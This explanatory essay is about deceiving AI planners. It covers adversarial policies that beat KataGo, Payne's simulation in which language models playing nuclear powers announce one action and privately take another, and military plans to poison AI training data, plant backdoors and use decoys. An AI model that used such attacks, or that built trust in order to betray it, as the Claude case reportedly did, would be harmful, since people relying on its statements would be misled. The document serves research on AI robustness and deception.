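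In the second half, the sender shows red in situation B. L's total after red is 25 from the first half, and L now loses 1 each time the receiver chooses it, so its lead is gone after 25 rounds. The right action is now M, but M's total still includes a loss of 250 from the first half. The receiver turns to R, whose total is 0, and stays with it for the remaining 225 red rounds. The sender wins 2 in each of these rounds, or 450 in all. In situation A, the sender shows a new signal, green, and the receiver soon learns to choose L. The sender's average over the whole game is about 0.45.

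(Lin and Chen's proof reuses the second signal for situation A instead of adding a third. With their printed payoffs, the receiver would keep choosing M there, and the sender would lose about as much as it gained from red.)

By the ordinary standard, the receiver has no regret after red. Its total is 0, and no fixed response would have done better, since L would have ended at −225 and M and R at 0. But its swap regret is large. Every time it chose R after red, the situation was B and M would have gained it 1, so replacing R with M on those occasions would have gained it 225.

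If a learner has low swap regret, then over all the rounds in which it took a given action after a given signal, no other single action would have done much better on average. One can then treat each pair of signal and action as a single, more detailed signal. The learner responded almost optimally to these detailed signals over the whole game, so the sender did hardly better than if it had committed to them from the start. The persuasion optimum is the most a sender can get by committing in this way.

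This protection comes with a weaker guarantee. In the standard results that Lin and Chen cite, the limit on swap regret is the limit on regret multiplied by the square root of the number of actions, so it is ten times as high for a planner with 100 possible actions. The protection also fails in some games where the receiver has private information.

In a zero-sum game, ordinary low regret is enough. The best fixed response to the deceiver's actual play would have kept the receiver's average loss at or below the value of the game, and a low-regret learner does almost as well. These guarantees all concern averages over many rounds, so they give the receiver little protection when one round matters more than the rest.

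### Practicing against a Go program

Once a planner has stopped learning, a deceiver can't teach it anything false, but a deceiver with a copy of the planner can practice against it until something works. Researchers demonstrated this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluation of each position with a search through possible continuations.

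Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could not see the victim's parameters, but it could query the victim's network about any position and used the responses to plan its moves. Training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's results improved.

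Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. Trained with 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute, it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. A simple rule against ending the game early stopped it completely. They then trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of stones. This one used about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and also worked when KataGo searched deeply.

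| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. More search helped, but it was not a practical fix. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and when it searches 10 million, each move takes more than an hour on good home hardware.

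The adversary played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. It exploited one weakness to beat an opponent that could easily defeat those amateurs.

Both players in Go see the whole board and know the rules, so KataGo had full information about the game. It failed at optimization because it misjudged where visible positions would lead. In most of its losses, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the end. Better reconnaissance would not have helped, because the board already showed everything needed to calculate the danger correctly.

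Other strong programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players later beat several more leading programs in the same way.

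### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from dangerous positions of this kind. In one test, the original adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained version of KataGo. After further training, about half as much as it had originally needed, the adversary won 47 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

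Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense further and tried two others. In one, KataGo trained for nine rounds, each time against a new attack found by an adversary. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design had caused the weakness. All three defenses failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives results for the first two defenses.

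| Defense | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, compared with the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from dangerous positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Not stated here |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| The same, with a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

After nine rounds, the defended victim beat every earlier adversary in the series, and new attacks succeeded less often when it searched deeply. But it had come to recognize particular attacks without learning what they had in common. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, and a human novice could have learned to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that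 would reveal its mistake.

### Self-play with hidden pieces

Self-play has worked better in Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's earlier Stratego program did not reach the level of the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that surpassed the best human players and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

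Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks to give Niemeijer time to study the program's play. He knew that it wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned extra money for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. A version for Barrage Stratego, which has fewer pieces and rewards bluffing more, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the top four players.

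Randomness was essential to this success. Training rewarded Ataraxos for varying its choices, strongly at first and then gradually less. When Sokota and colleagues reduced this reward too quickly, the program improved fast but lost its variety, which often made it easy to exploit. The finished program draws its arrangements and moves at random from learned probabilities.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, their program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

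These results show that strong human players can't easily mislead such programs, even with many games to look for a weakness. The programs might still lose to an adversary trained against them, as KataGo did, though it had also looked unbeatable to human players. Niemeijer had 20 games to experiment, while KataGo's adversary practiced for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor.

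Ataraxos may also have a weakness that a Go program can't have, because it has to estimate what the hidden pieces are. It does this with a network trained on games against itself, so it interprets an opponent's moves as if Ataraxos had made them, much as the planner in the port game relied on old figures for radio traffic. An opponent that bluffs differently could make its estimates wrong. Sokota and colleagues trained the network to cope better with unfamiliar opponents, and the results against people suggest that any remaining error is small in ordinary play. An adversary trained against a frozen copy of Ataraxos would be a harder test.

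### What a copy of the target is worth

The Go experiments show roughly how much a deceiver gains by modeling its target well. With access to KataGo's network, an adversary that played poor Go won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version, but it won 6 percent or less against programs it had never practiced on. The human expert's success shows that a deceiver without a copy of its target can still practice on a similar program and adapt the strategy, especially if both programs learned in the same way.

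A deceiver with a copy of the target can also test attacks without the target learning from them. The bound on how often a Bayesian learner can be surprised applies only to encounters that the learner sees. An adversary can therefore lose thousands of games to the copy and then use only the successful attack on the real target. If the target's parameters are frozen, the same attack can work again after the first success.

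Randomizing removes part of this advantage, as it did in the port game, but it does not correct a misjudgment. While planning, KataGo's adversary modeled KataGo's replies as random draws from KataGo's network, without search, although KataGo did search. The adversary still won because KataGo misjudged a whole class of positions. Making KataGo's moves more random would probably not have prevented the loss.

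Retraining the defender makes the deceiver's copy of it out of date. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against, provided that it searched at least a little. The deceiver then needed a copy of the new version and more computing time. A defender that retrains often and keeps its current version private can therefore make each attack harder, although the deceiver in these experiments still used much less computing than the defender had used. If the new training data include the deceiver's behavior, retraining also gives the deceiver another chance to imitate someone else.

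## AI planners in simulated crises and military practice

Go and Stratego programs play games with fixed rules and no promises or threats. A planner in an international crisis also has to judge whether a rival means what it announces. Researchers have begun to test language models on this problem, while armed forces prepare to deceive each other's AI in the field.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

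In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its rival's credibility and forecast the rival's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

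The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, which Payne scored from −95 to 1,000. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that escalated further generally gained territory.

Each side saw the other's announcement only after both had moved, so an announcement couldn't mislead a rival about the action it accompanied. It could, however, shape the rival's expectations for later turns. The experiment mainly tests how models interpret an opponent's record, a problem that the target of a double agent also faces.

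Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions more aggressive than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Rivals' ratings of its announcements as highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Its forecasts of rivals that were within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
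| Its average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Its forecasts that were at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

The models' trust in their rivals roughly followed the evidence. Gemini kept its word least often, and its rivals trusted it least. The forecasts were less accurate than the percentages imply, because even Claude's average error of 85 points is nearly as large as the whole range of conventional options.

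The 50-point rule is lenient at the bottom of the scale and strict near the top. A model that announces the recall of its ambassador and then sends troops across the border still counts as consistent under this rule. But most neighboring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a model that goes one step further than it announced usually counts as inconsistent.

Payne claims that Claude built trust when stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. When Claude took actions rated below 200 points, they matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Of its actions rated between 200 and 500 points, 70 percent went further than announced. Payne remarks that Claude's rivals failed to adapt, although they could see the pattern in their records. But he sorted the results by the action Claude took, which its rivals didn't know in advance. To adapt, they needed to know how often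 Claude followed a mild announcement with a nuclear action, and it may have done so rarely.

### When a good record misled the models

The most damaging errors came in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. In at least four of those wins, its opponent had forecast a much milder move than the one that ended the game.

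| Crisis and opponent | Opponent's forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Race for minerals, Claude | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) |
| Standoff over territory, Claude | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat against major cities (850) |
| Threat to the regime, Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, Gemini | Nuclear threat against forces (350) | Final warning before a strategic strike (950) |

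GPT-5.2 was behind going into the last turn of the race for minerals, and the side holding more territory at the end would win everything. Claude saw no reason for GPT-5.2 to change tactics, noting that its actions had matched its announcements for five turns in a row. As with a double agent, a good record built while the stakes were low was weak evidence about the decisive move. Claude knew about the deadline and could have allowed for this.

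The losing models sometimes identified the danger. In the standoff, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. In one game, Gemini raised the suspicion that repeated empty threats could hide preparations for a real strike. Neither changed its forecast enough. Similarly, the models in Foster's experiments calculated the right probabilities and then did not use them.

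Payne presents the regime crisis as a case in which GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for bluffing. On the second-to-last turn, it threatened a nuclear attack but used only conventional forces. On the final turn, it announced a move worth 725 points and made that move. A random accident built into the simulation raised the result to 1,000. Gemini hadn't seen the final announcement and erred by relying on an accurate record of GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs.

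Such accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended, and no model told its rival. In the examples Payne quotes, the rivals attributed the escalation to the other side's character. Accidents make it harder to learn from a rival's record, because a broken promise may result from a lie or a malfunction.

Misplaced confidence probably contributed to these defeats, but the wrong forecasts don't prove that it caused them. Payne did not replay the final turns with correct forecasts, and a model that predicted the escalation might still have lost.

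### What the simulation leaves out

Payne's software showed each model its rival's last five announcements and actions and marked whether they matched. It kept major breaches on a separate list for longer, reducing their weight by about 15 percent per turn. The model was then prompted to rate its rival's credibility. A planner in the field would have to notice an inconsistency, record it and decide that it mattered without this help.

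The record was also accurate, and the models had no second source to compare with it, so the experiment can't show how well a language model detects false evidence or weighs conflicting reports. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the other differences between scenarios. He expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested, and they have.

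The rules may also explain some of the behavior. In Payne's game, territory went to the side that escalated further, which gave every model a reason to do more than its rival expected. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received more nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so the results don't show which difference from Payne's design mattered.

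League and Dawson also found a weakness that a deceiver could use without planting any false evidence. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game, so an opponent who knew this could prepare for the invasion. Running the same model many times wouldn't reveal whether such a habit is a mistake, since every copy has it. League and Dawson therefore want to compare AI players with people, historical cases and calculated equilibria.

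Two other wargames put an AI in command against people. *Playing the Adversary*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, evaluates an AI that played Russia against NATO defense attachés in an Arctic crisis. The AI put realistic pressure on the attachés through ambiguous and deniable operations, but it represented leaders' psychology and friction within institutions poorly. The evaluation covers how convincing the AI was as an adversary, not how easily the attachés could mislead it.

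A planned US Marine Corps tournament could provide better evidence. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that the online contest is scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. Participants will face a program from the company Strategy Robot that uses computational game theory and adapts its plans during play. The simulations include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Four months may be long enough for players to find a feint that works repeatedly, as a human expert did against a leading Go program. To identify deception, the organizers would need to record the program's predictions as well as who won, because a player can also win by fighting better.

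### Does AI help the deceiver or the target?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI will probably help hiders more than searchers. Military planners have often improvised their deceptions. With machine learning, they could work systematically by training one program to produce fakes and another to detect them, with each improving in response to the other. This technique produces convincing photographs of imaginary people, and it could also produce the radar or heat signature of a missile launcher that doesn't exist.

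The deceiver also has better data, because it can study its own forces as closely as it likes, while the enemy has to learn from incomplete and sometimes false observations. To detect fakes, the enemy needs genuine examples for comparison, and the deceiver can contaminate these examples by mixing fakes into its real radio traffic. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to lead to "fog of war machines," automated planners that coordinate decoys, signals and real equipment to confuse an enemy.

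Geist and Blumenthal's third argument concerns sensor fusion, which combines reports from many sensors to estimate where many targets are. The exact calculation is too hard, so programs use approximations, which quickly perform worse in heavy noise and clutter. A deceiver could design false evidence to exploit the errors in these approximations. They add that wrong assumptions would lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions.

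The formal results imply that in a zero-sum conflict with a planner that understands its sensors, a perfect fog machine would make an expensive surveillance system worthless but do no further damage. In practice, the damage could be greater, because an army that has cut its reserves in reliance on surveillance may no longer be able to carry out the strategy it would have used without sensors.

A planner that makes wrong assumptions about its sensor data can do worse than it would with no sensors. To exploit this, the deceiver has to find a mistake that the enemy's planner actually makes. A fake that passes the deceiver's own detector may fail against the enemy's, just as an adversary program trained to beat KataGo won few games against other Go programs.

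The opposing view is that sensors will become so numerous and so good that nothing can hide. Geist and Blumenthal quote a *Foreign Affairs* essay that predicts this, and they answer that forecasters have promised a transparent battlefield since the 1990s. It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that deception will take more effort with each additional check, even if it remains possible. For example, a false tank might have to look real on camera, radar and heat sensors, leave plausible tracks, and match the radio traffic around it.

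The honeypot formula gives a rough estimate of how quickly extra sensors increase the number of decoys a defender needs. Suppose each sensor independently flags half of all decoys and 5 percent of real targets, and the attacker strikes only objects that no sensor flags. With the payoffs used in the honeypot example, five such sensors raise the number of decoys needed per real target from 2 to about 50.

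How quickly the enemy is likely to expose a deception also matters. Suppose a deception has to last 36 hours, as in the US manual's example, and the enemy checks every hour. If each check has a 1 percent chance of exposing the deception, it has a 70 percent chance of lasting that long. Raising the chance per check to 10 percent reduces that to 2 percent.

These figures depend on the checks being independent. Five sensors that respond to the same false signature provide little more protection than one, and a flaw in the program that combines their reports could affect all five. Adding sensors therefore helps a planner most when the sensors fail for different reasons and the planner has accurate failure rates for each. Geist and Blumenthal's argument is strongest when one program merges all the evidence and was trained on data the enemy could influence.

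They also foresee a harm that zero-sum models leave out. If convincing fakes are easy to make, a country may be unable to prove that it isn't preparing an attack. Both sides would then spend more on readiness, although both would be better off if honest evidence were credible.

### Fooling a classifier and misleading a planner

Most public accounts of how armed forces plan to deceive AI concern software that recognizes objects or patterns. A recognition error doesn't necessarily mislead a planner that accounts for how reliable its sources are. Suppose that a quarter of the objects on a range that look like guns are real and the rest are decoys, and that recognition software labels 95 percent of each group as guns. The label then doesn't help distinguish guns from decoys, so a planner that uses these rates keeps its probability that a labeled object is real at 25 percent. A planner that relies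 on an old test, in which the software mislabeled only 5 percent of decoys, raises it to 86 percent.

The decoys fool the software in both cases, but they mislead only the planner that overrates the software. An attacker can cause this mistake by corrupting training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model fail only when a chosen trigger appears. The model still passes ordinary tests, so the planner has no reason to doubt the error rates measured in those tests.

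Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a concept from *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army, for attacking an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power. Troops can target the data by supplying junk or altering how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They can target the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit a model's weak spots. They can target the computing power by attacking data centers or flooding the area with electromagnetic noise.

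Some of the advice comes closer to deceiving a planner. Chinese analysts recommend unexpected maneuvers to defeat systems trained on familiar patterns. They also want their own commanders to practice recognizing and overruling bad AI advice. A commander who does this treats the software as one source among several, as the planner with accurate error rates does.

Defense One also recounts an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one force fired at decoy guns and imitated signals and appeared to have destroyed the other's artillery. Its shots revealed where its own batteries were, and it had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the organizers stopped the exercise. Defense One reports that the decoys deceived the force's AI-assisted targeting. But this explanation came from the winning commander, and there was no comparison with gunners working without AI. The exercise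 therefore can't show whether the software made the deception easier, or whether the software or a person decided to fire.

A US Department of Defense project aims to deceive software that analyzes patterns in mobile phone data. According to Military Times' *Pentagon wants to use AI generated personalities for decoy cellphones* (2026), the department asked small companies to design a portable device that produces the phone signals of imaginary people. Each device must imitate at least two people and eventually four or more, weigh less than two pounds, and run for up to 36 hours. It should first defeat basic traffic analysis, then ultimately tracking by advanced AI.

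The department worries that an enemy could learn a unit's daily routine and notice when it changes before a mission. Suppose a unit goes on a mission on 10 days out of 100, and its phone activity changes on 9 of those days and on 9 of the other 90. An observer who sees a change should put the probability of a mission at 50 percent. If false phones keep up the normal routine on 8 of the 9 mission days that would have shown a change, this probability falls to 10 percent, the same as before the observer looked. The unit could get the same result by faking changes on days without a mission, but it would have to fake them on 72 additional days.

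A realistic routine therefore takes far fewer resources than constant false alarms, provided that the phones look normal. The observer may also have other sources that false phones can't affect, such as satellite images of vehicles leaving the base. The request is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy. Military Times describes a first phase for design and algorithms, followed by a prototype.

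The fake radio call that Maurin made at Pokrovsk reached decision makers who could check their sources, but they were people, not AI planners. He pretended to be calling for help from a trench that his side planned to occupy the next day, though he and his colleagues didn't know who held it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker and searching the trench. By sending them to verify the call, the Russians revealed that they had already taken the position.

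The call worked even though the Russians checked it. In most models where the target can test its evidence, the deceiver can't see the test or learn from it. At Pokrovsk, the deceiver got the information it wanted from the check itself. An AI planner that sends a drone to investigate every doubtful report could reveal its position or its interests in the same way.

Maurin's other main example is the unarmed decoy drones that Russia sends with its armed ones. They cost less than $10,000 each and carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. According to press reports he cites, they make up half of some swarms. A Western missile that shoots one down costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

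Even a defender that knows all this may have to shoot. If half the drones are armed and the defender can't tell which, an interceptor that always hits is worth firing whenever an armed drone would do more than twice the interceptor's price in damage. At $500,000 per missile, the defender spends an average of $1 million for every armed drone it destroys. With a Ukrainian interceptor that costs $2,500, it spends $5,000, and shooting down a decoy may cost less than building it. The decoys drain the defender's resources without misleading it about how many drones are armed.

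Maurin wants armies to aim such deceptions at the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. He says the effect on automated classifiers is a proposal and that he has not seen it demonstrated. He also founded a company that develops decoys, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea. He expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognize a known decoy, so decoys with a new signature may work only until the enemy has captured and studied a few of them.
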